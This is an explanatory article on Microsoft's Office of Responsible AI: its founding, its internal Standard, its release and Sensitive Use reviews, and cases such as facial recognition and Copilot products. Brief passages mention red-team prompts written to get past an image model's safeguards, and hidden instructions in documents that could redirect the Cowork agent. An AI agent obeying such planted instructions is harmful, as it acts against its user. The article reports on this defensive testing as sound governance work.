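# Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI under Natasha Crampton: history and record

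## How the office was founded and where it sits in Microsoft

The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft created in 2019, writes the company's internal rules for artificial intelligence and reviews the uses most likely to harm people. Natasha Crampton, a lawyer from New Zealand and the company's first Chief Responsible AI Officer, leads it. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for foreseeing the harm an AI system may do, from a biased decision to a physical injury, and reducing it before and after the system goes on sale.

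Microsoft sells much of its AI as general-purpose tools, which customers apply in places its engineers never see. The company's latest annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives examples of uses that call for extra care, including software that sets priorities for access to healthcare, alert systems that protect factory workers, and cameras in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble. Without common rules, each product group would decide such cases for itself. Microsoft also has to account for legislation, and it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its rules over the past year.

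Microsoft also acknowledges a commercial motive. In the foreword to the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Crampton and Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president, call trustworthy AI good for business. They cite a survey by the market research firm IDC in which over 30% of respondents named a lack of governance and risk management solutions as the top barrier to adopting AI. The figure deserves some caution because the survey carries Microsoft's name and Microsoft sells such solutions.

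### Aether and the six principles

The office grew out of an advisory committee called Aether. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the committee in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website. The same page gives 2017 as the committee's first year, probably because the two men agreed on it in 2016 and it began work the year after. The name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", though Microsoft's 2025 report adds "effects".

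Aether brought together people from across Microsoft who knew about AI, ethics, law and policy, and divided them into working groups on particular subjects. In 2017 one of these groups proposed criteria for deciding which applications were sensitive enough to need special review before deployment. The group took its hardest cases to the full committee. When a case raised a question that would come up again, Aether put the question to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. Aether's role was advisory, but *Aether Committee* reports that these reviews led the company to turn down some customers' projects and put limits on others.

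Aether also helped to develop the company's AI principles. Microsoft dates the first draft to 2016, citing an article that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, published in Slate that June. It dates their formal adoption to 2018. The six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's internal AI projects, explains them. A fair system treats people equitably when it allocates opportunities, resources or information. A reliable one works well even in conditions its makers did not plan for. Privacy and security should be part of the design from the start, and inclusiveness means serving people of all backgrounds and abilities. Transparency means that people correctly understand what a system can do, and accountability means that people remain answerable for the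 system and in control of it.

Few people would object to any of these principles, which is part of their weakness as instructions. An engineer can't use "fairness" alone to decide how many errors a speech recogniser may make with a regional accent. Microsoft needed people to turn the principles into requirements and check that teams met them.

### The new office and its head

In 2019 Aether helped to form the Office of Responsible AI, which took over several of the committee's functions, including the review of sensitive uses, and made them more formal. The office also worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns the principles into requirements. *Aether Committee* does not explain why the work was divided this way. A plausible reason is that a review required of product teams across a large company needs permanent staff and a record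 of precedent, which a committee of people with other jobs would struggle to provide.

Crampton came to the office from Aether, where she had been lead counsel. She is originally from Auckland, according to RNZ's *Calling home Natasha Crampton in Seattle USA*. A biography from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, records that she graduated from the University of Auckland and worked on copyright, privacy, and internet safety and security for law firms in Australia and New Zealand. LawFuel's *The Visionary New Zealand Lawyer Leading Microsoft’s Ethical AI Revolution* identifies one of the firms as Simpson Grierson. She then spent seven years in Microsoft's Australian and New Zealand subsidiaries, helping customers in highly regulated industries move to the cloud. She has held her present title since 2019, according to ChIPs' speaker biography, *Natasha Crampton*. UN Global Compact's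 *Natasha Crampton* records that she established the office and served, in a personal capacity, on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

Crampton has made her career as a lawyer, and the office works somewhat as a lawyer would, using written criteria, reviewing individual cases and considering how earlier ones were decided. The size of its staff is less clear. LawFuel describes her as leading a team of 350 worldwide, but that figure more likely covers people across the company who work on responsible AI than the office's own staff.

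### Crampton's account of the job

*Building a responsible AI to partner with humankind*, an episode of the podcast *Pivotal with Hayete Gallot* featuring Crampton, describes her job as both working with Microsoft's engineering teams so that new products meet the Standard and taking part in the wider debate about what laws and norms AI needs.

When discussing the office's internal work, Crampton often argues that responsibility should be part of an AI system's design rather than an afterthought, as she told Alice Chambers of Technology Record. Her example was a new model that Microsoft received from its partner OpenAI in the summer of 2022. Microsoft immediately assembled testers to probe the raw model's capabilities and limits, and their findings shaped the safeguards it planned for the products it would build on the model.

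In May 2023, two months after Microsoft had laid off a separate AI ethics team, Crampton published a post that Microsoft's blog archive lists as "Reflecting on our responsible AI program: Three critical elements for progress". Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) summarised the elements as committed leadership, a system of governance and more staff. By 2026 her emphasis had moved to what happens after a product's release. In her foreword to that year's transparency report, she calls responsible AI "a continuous discipline" and argues that governance has to be adaptable as well as robust, because the systems and the questions about them keep changing.

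Her public work has become more international over the same years. She wrote about Microsoft's AI commitments before the UK's AI Safety Summit in October 2023, and with Smith about global governance in September 2024. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, the company's list of posts on the subject, includes her May 2026 post on testing AI with the American and British government institutes for AI evaluation. Two months later, she discussed data centres, the digital divide and AI sovereignty in an interview with Euronews, *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). AI sovereignty usually means a country's control over the AI it depends on, and she argues that a country can have this control without acting alone. Her view is defensible, and it is also convenient for Microsoft, which sells cloud services to governments.

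This outside work is part of the office's mandate. Amanda Craig Deckard leads a global public policy team within the office, according to her Microsoft staff profile, *Amanda Craig Deckard*. A Microsoft job notice from September 2025, *Senior Strategist of Public Policy, Office of Responsible AI*, describes a role developing and advancing the company's policy positions and equipping its government affairs staff for advocacy. The notice lists three sister teams, which handle internal policy, sensitive uses and emerging technologies, and governance and legal work. The same office therefore oversees Microsoft's AI products and argues the company's case to legislators. Reviewers can tell lobbyists which proposed rules would work in practice, but the arrangement also gives the office a stake in showing that the company's own controls are enough.

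### Advice, oversight and engineering

Several groups at Microsoft work on responsible AI, and their names are easy to confuse. To see how their functions differ, suppose a team making recruitment software wants to add a feature that scores recordings of job interviews.

The product team would design the feature and write the impact assessment, which describes the feature's purpose, possible harms and planned safeguards. Specialists elsewhere in engineering and research would help test it. The AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's systems as a hostile user would, might look for a phrase that a candidate could say to raise the score. Microsoft Research, the company's scientific arm, might ask whether the score measures anything. Its Sociotechnical Alignment Center studies whether tests of generative AI are valid, and Microsoft reports that the center found serious gaps in some commonly used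 measures.

The office would get involved because the score could affect who gets a job. That makes the feature a Sensitive Use, Microsoft's category for AI that could change a person's life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. The team would have to report it, and the office's reviewers would consider the case along with earlier decisions on similar ones. They might require a human recruiter to make every decision, or advise against the feature.

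Aether's experts would be useful in assessing whether software can infer anything about a candidate's ability from the way that person speaks, a question the existing rules might not address. They would advise the office, the engineers and senior leadership, who would make the decision about the feature.

Aether organises "Laser studies" of technology that is new enough, in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on one subject. Two of these examined early versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release. Aether also runs longer projects. One that started in 2019 looked for technical ways to certify where a photograph or video came from. It led to an alliance with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and The New York Times, and later to the Content Credentials industry standard.

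Microsoft's 2025 report lists Aether as part of the company's "Responsible AI community", along with the AI Red Team and Microsoft Research. The 2026 report does not mention Aether where it describes the people and processes behind the programme. This is weak evidence that Aether has declined, because the description covers only the governance network of executives and champions, and the 2025 report had already placed Aether outside that network. The undated *Aether Committee* describes Aether's advisory work in the present tense.

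Product divisions also have their own specialists. The job notice *Technical Program Manager Responsible AI*, from Microsoft AI, the division that develops the Copilot assistant, describes a team of responsible AI practitioners who work on the product day to day and consult the office.

### Who answers to whom

Microsoft's business divisions are responsible for following the rules. At the lowest level are the Responsible AI champions, a programme launched in 2020, who work in product groups, review impact assessments and help colleagues apply the Standard. A lead champion steers the champions in each organisation and works with a division lead, who runs the processes for the whole division. The division lead updates the corporate vice president accountable for the group's compliance. Microsoft describes these vice presidents as senior leaders who usually report directly to someone at executive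 vice president level.

The vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The council meets every quarter to oversee progress across the company. It is under the board of directors, whose Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee receives regular reports on the programme and gives guidance.

The office sits outside this chain, where it defines the roles, writes the procedures and runs reviews. A senior leader of each division answers for that division's compliance. The advantage is that this leader can order a change to a product and see that it happens, but the same leader may also have a launch date to meet. How well the arrangement works depends a good deal on whether the office can enforce its objections, which depends partly on its position in the company.

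The office is formally part of Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs, the department that handles Microsoft's legal work and its relations with governments. Microsoft's *Assistant General Counsel, Responsible AI* (2025), a February job notice, places it there, as does the September 2025 notice. Neither notice names the executive Crampton reports to. Hutson signed the 2025 foreword with Crampton, but that does not establish whether Crampton reports to Hutson, and Crampton signed the 2026 foreword alone.

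In one article on its internal projects, Microsoft says the office "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". The board is unlikely to directly supervise a team inside the legal department, and the transparency reports describe a looser relationship, in which the company's responsible AI leaders brief a board committee and ask for its guidance. The difference matters because internal auditors at large listed companies commonly answer to the board's audit committee, so that the managers they examine cannot easily pressure them. The transparency reports mention no comparable protection for Crampton in their accounts of the governance structure.

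## How the office sets policy and how product teams apply it

### How a rule is made

According to Microsoft's 2025 report, the office decides which policies to write first by looking at new laws, product plans, the findings of release reviews and red teaming, and lessons from incidents. It then leads the drafting and consults researchers, engineers, lawyers and other policy specialists, while a separate responsible AI engineering team builds tools and writes technical instructions for following the policy. Engineering teams see the policy and the tools together before the launch, so that they know what the company will expect of them.

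One example is Microsoft's preparation for the European Union's AI Act. The Act's first bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and cover practices such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly). Microsoft surveyed its engineering teams to find out whether any system might involve a banned practice, and experts read the answers and followed up where something was unclear. The company also added to its internal list of restricted uses, gave its sales and marketing staff new guidance, and changed its customer contracts to prohibit social scoring expressly. The survey questions remain in the workflow tool that teams use for their responsible AI paperwork, so they also apply to new systems.

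The office had a legal text and a deadline to work from with the AI Act, but it often has neither for newer technology. In 2025 it launched an Emerging Technologies programme to advise teams early on capabilities that formal policy may not cover yet. Microsoft's 2026 report mentions two such capabilities: AI that remembers its users, and agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using other software as it goes.

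### The Standard and what it asks of a team

The Standard is the office's main body of rules. Microsoft launched the first version internally in the autumn of 2019 and later spent about a year writing the second. A core group of more than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers, wrote that version, according to Microsoft's reference guide.

The Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022), released in June 2022, groups 17 goals under the six principles. Most goals have a list of requirements, often with recommended tools. Fairness has three goals and 25 requirements, while the goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness only refer teams to other company policies.

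One of the fairness goals draws on Microsoft's experience with speech recognition. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. In the post announcing the Standard, Microsoft (2022) conceded that its pre-release testing had not covered the diversity of people's speech well enough. The company brought in a sociolinguist, an expert on how language varies between social groups, and tried to collect more data. The Standard makes these steps requirements for other teams.

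The "quality of service" goal is that a system should work about equally well for different demographic groups. A team building a speech recogniser would first list in the impact assessment the groups that might get worse results, including groups that combine several characteristics, such as older speakers of a regional dialect. It would then check whether its data represented those groups, collect more where necessary, and write down how it planned to test the system, including the measures and data it would use.

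Next the team would set its release criteria. For each measure, it would record any minimum performance level that every group must reach and the largest gap it will accept between groups. Suppose it allows at most 15 wrong words in 100 for any group and a gap of at most 4 between groups. If tests find 8 wrong words for one group and 14 for another, the system meets the first criterion but fails the second. The team would have to re-examine its training data and design, and consult a lawyer about any trade-offs. If a gap remained, the team would have to document any justifiable factors behind it, such as background noise, and tell customers which groups might get worse results.

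The numbers in this example are invented because teams set their own under the Standard. That is sensible, since one limit would hardly suit both medical dictation and holiday video captions. But a team can set itself an easy target, and under this goal it can still release a product that misses the target if it documents and discloses the shortfall. Much therefore depends on the people who check the team's choices.

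Much of that checking happens through the impact assessment, which every AI system must have. The team fills in the office's template early, usually while defining the product, and needs its reviewers' approval before development starts. It must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. The team's own organisation determines the reviewers through its compliance process, so the office does not have to approve every assessment.

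### The retirement of emotion recognition

The Standard had an immediate public effect. When Microsoft announced it, the company also said it was retiring features of Azure Face, its face analysis service for software developers, that inferred people's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup.

The decision applied another of the Standard's goals, that a system should be "fit for purpose". This goal requires a team to explain how its system will solve the intended problem and how well its inputs and outputs represent the things they stand for. For emotion recognition, that means explaining how well a facial expression represents what a person feels. Scientists do not agree on what emotions are, as experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed out, and a more accurate model would not have resolved that disagreement. The experts had also warned that the inferences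 might not hold across regions and demographic groups, and had raised privacy concerns.

Microsoft did not ban emotion recognition entirely. It ruled out "open-ended API access", which would let developers use the feature in their own software for any purpose, and promised to examine other systems that claim to infer emotions. It gave detailed reasons only for the emotion features, and those reasons do not obviously apply to detecting a beard. Still, it withdrew features from a product it was already selling, which is better evidence that the rules matter than a statement of principle would be.

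### Generative AI and frontier models

Microsoft published the second version of the Standard five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers of earlier machine learning systems could often assess the risks of a single model with a defined use, but people can ask a chatbot about almost anything.

In 2023 Microsoft added requirements for generative AI. Its 2024 report organises them around four functions from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities. Teams then "map" the risks, "measure" how common they are and how well the safeguards work, and "manage" the risks with safeguards and monitoring. A team that uses a pre-trained model must also review the available information about the model's capabilities and limits.

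More specific guidance on subjects such as persistent memory and autonomous agents followed in 2024 and 2025. In February 2025 Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework for the most advanced models. The framework grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other organisations made in May 2024. Under it, the company watches for capabilities that someone could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. It then assesses and reduces the risks so that it can deploy the models securely.

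Microsoft updated the framework in early 2026 and describes the update in two ways in its 2026 report. In one passage, the company lists it among its responses to more capable agents and says it was meant to address the risk of "loss of control", in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. In another, it says the update clarified how it tracks such risks and disclosed more about its testing, but did not change operational policy. Both descriptions can be true if Microsoft was already tracking loss of control, in which case the update made the company more open about its practice but did not make the practice stricter.

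### The 2026 rewrite

By 2026 the Standard had accumulated many additions, and Microsoft decided to reorganise it. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part in the rewrite.

The new version of the Standard separates Microsoft's roles as a developer and a deployer of AI. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. The Deployer Chapter, which is new to the Standard, covers other companies' applications that Microsoft provides to its own staff or to outside users through its websites and products. The Developer Chapter still applies when Microsoft's employees use its own Copilot.

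A company that deploys someone else's application usually knows less about it than the developer does. Under the Deployer Chapter, a team therefore starts with the developer's documentation and checks the application's purpose and limits, and whether the planned use is sensitive or restricted. A restricted use cannot go ahead. The team then assesses the risks of its own use, including foreseeable misuse, adds safeguards, and records the remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. After launch, it must monitor the application and have a plan for incidents.

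The Developer Chapter divides AI into three layers. The bottom layer consists of models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's general-purpose reasoning model. The middle layer consists of platform services, such as Foundry Agent Service, which customers use to build and run their own agents. The top layer consists of applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The division is useful because teams at each layer control different things. For example, a model team can remove violent images from the training data, while an application team can decide who may use the product and what warnings they see. Agents can appear at any layer, so Microsoft did not give them a separate layer.

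Each layer has core requirements, which always apply, and scenario requirements, which apply only in certain cases, such as frontier models or agents. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for additional measures. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, which are subject to some of the company's most rigorous controls. With this structure, the office can change the rules for agents, for example, without revising the other requirements. But a team that misjudges its product at the first step may never see the requirements that matter most.

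The Sensitive Interactions Policy, a new set of scenario requirements, covers AI that holds open-ended conversations, remembers its users and adapts to them from one session to the next. Microsoft is concerned that people may come to depend on such a system emotionally or trust it too much. Teams must use techniques to prevent behaviour that makes the system seem like a person, and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young people get extra protection. In Microsoft's consumer products the safeguards include instructions to the model, filters, planned responses to talk of suicide or self-harm, age-based access and parental controls.

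The policy conflicts to some extent with what makes these products appealing. Memory and personalisation are selling points, and it is hard to make a chatbot friendly without making it seem a little human. The policy's effect will depend largely on where the office sets the limits, which Microsoft's summary is too general to show. Microsoft's descriptions of the rewrite as a whole cover its structure but not the individual requirements, so the 2022 text is still the better guide to what a rule looks like in practice.

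### Release review

Before Microsoft launches a generative AI product or feature, experts from its responsible AI community check the product team's work. The process now starts with a small set of factual questions about the product. The answers determine its risk level, and software directs the team to the matching requirements. The team completes an impact assessment and privacy and security reviews, tests the product and adds safeguards, often with help from a champion. Senior experts then review the test results and safeguards, and can recommend or require changes before launch. If they find gaps, they work with the team and its leaders to decide what to do. Microsoft often releases the product to a limited group first, so the team can find problems before more people use it.

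The company's account of MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in autumn 2025, illustrates the testing involved. The team first tried the model without external filters and found that it could produce some harmful images, especially when testers wrote prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The team then switched on filters for prompts and images, tested the model on its own set of adversarial prompts, and added detectors for difficult cases. Next, it tested the improved filters on a public benchmarking platform. In a final check on child safety, the team found that the model could put children in pictures without being explicitly asked to. It made the filter more sensitive and accepted that this would also block some harmless images.

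In Microsoft's tests, Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that can process speech, inferred sensitive attributes from people's voices in 27% of prompts, most often personality characteristics and country or region of origin. An instruction telling the model not to make such inferences cut the rate to 0.4%, according to Microsoft's 2025 report. But Microsoft also released the model openly, so developers who run their own copies can leave the instruction out.

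Teams submitted more than 1,300 cases for release review in 2024 and nearly 2,500, or about ten per working day, between July 2025 and June 2026. The volume has almost certainly grown, but it is hard to tell exactly how much. Neither figure includes January to June 2025, and Microsoft variously describes the latest total as cases "submitted" for guidance, reviews "conducted" and releases "assessed". These could be different counts, because a submission need not end in a completed review.

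The 2026 report is also unclear about how many of the cases involved agents. One passage puts the share at 30% of the releases, while others put it at over 30% of the separate Sensitive Use reviews. Both figures may be right, or Microsoft may have attached one to the wrong total.

The growth in volume does not show that the reviews have become more thorough. Automatic sorting should leave experts more time for difficult products, and Microsoft has added quality controls to check that products get the right level of scrutiny. But the sorting relies on answers from employees who may be in a hurry to launch. In their accounts of release review, the three transparency reports omit the most useful figure, the number of products that reviewers delayed or stopped.

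### Who can overrule the office

The 2022 Standard gives the office the final decision only in some cases. The clearest is when a system cannot meet the release criteria for a Sensitive Use that requires higher quality than its ordinary uses. The office then reviews the results and decides how to proceed. Teams must also bring the office any unresolved problems in following the Standard.

The office has less control over other systems. If a product misses its criteria for human oversight, for example, the team must consult the reviewers named in its impact assessment and write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. The team has to consult the office only if the product is a Sensitive Use. This provision does not require the team to delay the release in the meantime.

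The Standard does not provide for appeals against the office's decisions. Judging by the company's hierarchy, Nadella could presumably overrule the office as chief executive, and a vice president who disagreed with Crampton would probably take the matter to the Responsible AI Council. Microsoft and OpenAI have also had a joint safety board for frontier models. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, describes the board as reviewing these models before release.

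The divisions and their accountable vice presidents are mainly responsible for enforcement. Since September 2024, a dashboard has also tracked which parts of Microsoft use the workflow tool and complete its requirements. Employees can report concerns through the company's whistleblowing process, which Microsoft updated over the past year to address AI. These arrangements are reasonable, although a dashboard can show that a team has completed a form without showing whether the answers are good. The transparency reports' accounts of governance mention no penalty for breaking the Standard.

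### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

In September 2026 the Microsoft AI division published its own draft rules, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The 37-page document is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). One of its aims is to keep people in control of superintelligence, or AI that would far surpass human abilities. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) presents the draft as a public consultation, so the final version may differ.

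The Standard mostly covers what teams must do when they build or deploy AI, while the Code limits how the company's own MAI models behave (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The two overlap somewhat, because the Code also constrains how Microsoft trains and deploys these models. But the MAI models are already subject to the Standard, and the 2026 report uses several of them to illustrate how teams apply it. The Code is best understood as an additional set of rules for one family of models. It would not cover the OpenAI models that Microsoft also builds into its products.

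The office's role in the Code is harder to establish. Every division is accountable for following the Standard, so a division's own code could add to the Standard but should not be able to exempt the division from any of it. In practice, though, the people who train a model influence its behaviour more than reviewers who see it later, and they have now begun to write public rules for it too.

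## How sensitive uses of AI are reviewed

Sensitive Use review covers AI of any kind, generative or not, when the consequences for people could be serious. Employees must report a system to the office if its foreseeable use or misuse meets at least one of three criteria. Microsoft's 2026 report gives an example of each:

- The system could have a "consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities". The example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
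- It could cause "significant physical or psychological injury". The example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
- It could "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize an individual's human rights". The example is computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble.

A product with a good purpose can still meet these criteria. An alert system is meant to prevent accidents, but a worker who relies on it could get hurt if it fails. The criteria also cover misuse, so harmless intentions don't exempt a team from review.

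The first criterion has become broader. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft online training unit, gives an older version, which covers AI that might directly lead to someone being denied a service such as housing, insurance or education. Software that ranks job applicants without rejecting any of them might have fallen outside that wording, but it clearly affects life opportunities.

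### Sensitive, restricted and unsupported uses

Microsoft can permit a Sensitive Use, and most of the examples it has published went on sale. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a submission to an international reporting scheme, defines separate terms for uses that the company limits or advises against. Another control, Limited Access, applies to a whole service.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
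|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Use | The team must notify the office and go through extra governance steps | A tool that drafts part of a radiology report |
| Restricted use | The office has set specific limits or a ban | Social scoring |
| Unsupported use | The makers did not design or evaluate the system for this use, or Microsoft advises customers to avoid it | Asking a chatbot about a colleague's performance when its makers built it to explain workplace benefits |
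| Limited Access service | Only approved customers may use the service | Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice |

The office defines restricted uses and updates them periodically, while product teams identify unsupported uses in their impact assessments. The benefits chatbot example comes from Microsoft's 2024 report, which does not label it but describes a question that such a system shouldn't answer. The categories can overlap. For instance, a police force that wanted facial recognition would be requesting a Limited Access service for a Sensitive Use.

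A customer who wants a Limited Access service must apply, disclose the intended use and accept the terms. The use must be one Microsoft has already defined as acceptable. Government agencies must meet strict criteria to use facial recognition, and customers may not use Custom Neural Voice to impersonate political figures in a way that could mislead the public. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, customers may later have to confirm that their information is still accurate. This is a sensible precaution, but the system still relies heavily on customers to describe their plans honestly.

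The policy may also have become looser for language models. In 2024 it required customers to register before using Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The 2025 report's examples of Limited Access include only full control over that service's content filters, though Microsoft does not present them as a complete list.

### The course of a review

Microsoft has given both 2017 and 2018 as the year the review process began. The fullest description is in *Governing AI*, a policy paper Microsoft published in May 2023.

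A review starts when the people working on a project report it. The product team for Copilot for Security, an assistant for analysts who investigate cyberattacks, noticed while writing its impact assessment that the tool might qualify as a sensitive use. With help from its Responsible AI champion, the team submitted the project early in development. The office's Sensitive Uses team then confirmed that the tool met the criteria.

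The Sensitive Uses team sorts incoming cases and works on each with the project team and its champion. Its members include former data scientists, diplomats, lawyers and engineers. They read the impact assessment and product documents, question the project team, and often consult specialists elsewhere in Microsoft. Microsoft (2021) explained in an early account of the process that the reviewers deliberate on a case when they have no earlier decision to draw on.

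Particularly novel or high-impact cases go to the Sensitive Uses Panel, a group of Microsoft experts from around the world in fields such as engineering, human rights and law. The panel advises, and the Sensitive Uses team issues requirements, in addition to the Standard's general rules, that the project must meet to go ahead. In the older process under Aether, the company's senior leadership decided cases that were both novel and high-impact. The later accounts do not mention this step.

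As with release review, products often reach the public in stages. In May 2026 Microsoft opened Copilot Health, which answers questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices, to selected adults in the United States. It chose U.S. adults because its research before the release had involved them. A product may also return for further review as it develops. Custom Neural Voice did so several times.

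Outsiders can learn the criteria, the main steps and the kinds of people involved, but Microsoft's descriptions of the programme do not name the panel's members or state how many cases they receive, how long reviews take or what the precedents are. Outsiders know the requirements for particular products mainly from the case studies Microsoft chooses to publish.

### Facial recognition and synthetic voices

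The best-documented refusal involved a local police department in California that wanted to run real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras during patrols. Microsoft judged this premature and turned down the deal, partly because the technology would have to work in uncontrolled conditions and partly because no laws governed its use. The refusal is good evidence that the review process could stop a sale, but the company dates its "red line" against this use to as early as 2018, so the decision appears to be older than the office.

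Brad Smith discussed the case at Stanford University in April 2019, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019). He also said Microsoft had refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free, but had agreed to supply an American prison, where it expected the technology to operate in a limited environment and improve safety. Claims Journal reported that a Microsoft spokesman declined to name the customers the company had turned down, so the account is hard to check.

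Microsoft's training unit describes a similar request from a law enforcement agency, which wanted facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The reviewers considered each purpose separately. They would not support using it at traffic stops, because misidentification could lead to wrongful arrests and the technology was more likely to misidentify women and minorities. Microsoft explained the problem, and the agency dropped the idea.

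The reviewers allowed a small trial of the prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using the technology in other ways. Dividing the request let Microsoft refuse the most dangerous part without losing the customer. But it was a weaker outcome than refusing the whole contract, since prisoners can hardly decline to have their faces scanned.

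Microsoft went further in June 2020, when Smith announced that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The timing suggests that competitors' decisions, as well as Microsoft's own reviews, influenced this broader policy.

Microsoft's reviewers restricted the sale of Custom Neural Voice, a synthetic voice service, instead of rejecting it. People who expect to lose their voices can use it to "bank" them beforehand, but a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone. Microsoft limited who could buy the service and what they could do with it, and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was actively taking part. The review produced a general policy that Microsoft could apply to other services, and in 2022 the company extended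 similar controls to facial recognition, restricting it to customers and partners it works with directly.

### Three products that passed review

**Smart Impression** drafts the "impression" in a radiology report, the section that summarises the important findings and recommends next steps. Reviewers were concerned that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings. The product team tested for specific discrepancies, such as mentioning a finding that was not in the report or omitting a finding's location in the body.

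The feature is off by default. A radiologist requests a draft with a button or voice command, can edit or discard it, and must sign it off before it enters the patient's record. Microsoft first ran a private preview covering 40,000 reports by more than 100 radiologists, then conducted interviews and three site visits. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none.

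These figures show that many radiologists found the drafts usable, but they do not measure accuracy. A busy radiologist may approve a draft that contains a mistake, and the sign-off requirement only helps if the radiologist reads the draft carefully. Microsoft acknowledges that over-reliance is a common concern in its health reviews. The case study does not report how many accepted drafts contained clinically important errors, which would be a more useful figure.

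**Copilot Voice**, launched in October 2024, lets people have spoken conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It used the audio abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which created a risk that the assistant might imitate a real person's voice. Red teams inside and outside Microsoft tested both the model and the finished product. The product team then measured the risks using simulated conversations and conversations with human testers, and people checked the automated scores by reading the text or listening to the audio.

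To prevent imitation, the team added a mechanism that blocks any output too different from the voices users can choose. This is a neat solution because the system only has to compare its output with a short list of permitted voices, rather than recognise every voice it might copy. Microsoft does not report how often the mechanism misses an imitation or blocks a legitimate answer.

Copilot Cowork carries out office tasks such as sending emails and arranging meetings. Microsoft says the tool qualified for review because of its "agentic capabilities", which are not among the three criteria. The office may have reasoned that an agent with access to someone's email could foreseeably cause one of the listed harms, but Microsoft does not say which harm in the case study.

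The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified several risks, including hidden instructions in a document or web page that could redirect the agent. Cowork treats outside material with caution and warns the user about suspected attacks. It can access only what the user has permission to access, and it does not assess individual employees' performance. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

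The user must also approve any action that sends or changes content, unless they gave permission in their original instructions. This exception could matter a good deal, because someone who tells Cowork to summarise a contract and email the summary to a client has arguably approved the email before seeing it. Asking for confirmation every time would be safer, though people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

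### Counting cases

The office has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. The 2024 report gave a total of over 900, including 300 in 2023. Subtracting these figures gives an approximate rate for each period, if the 2024 report's total covers July 2019 to the end of 2023.

| Period | Submissions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to December 2022 | about 600 | 14 |
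| 2023 | 300 | 25 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | about 550 | 31 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | over 450 | 38 |

The totals are rounded, and Microsoft may not always have counted the same thing. *Governing AI* reported over 600 reviews by May 2023, which is hard to reconcile with about 600 submissions by the end of 2022 and a busy 2023. Microsoft may have counted reviews for the first figure and submissions for the second. Such differences are too small to explain the upward trend.

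Much of the growth probably came from generative AI, which accounted for nearly 70% of cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024. The 2026 report instead gives a share for agents, which made up over 30% of cases. Its summary applies that figure to release reviews, but the figure more likely refers to Sensitive Uses cases, because the section on Sensitive Uses breaks down the 450 cases in detail. Nearly 30% of those cases were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those systems were for healthcare and life sciences.

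The monthly rate of release reviews nearly doubled between 2024 and the year to June 2026, while the rate of Sensitive Use submissions rose by about a quarter over roughly the same time. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as a larger share of minor product updates. Teams may also be reporting a smaller proportion of the cases they should, and the published figures are not enough to rule this out.

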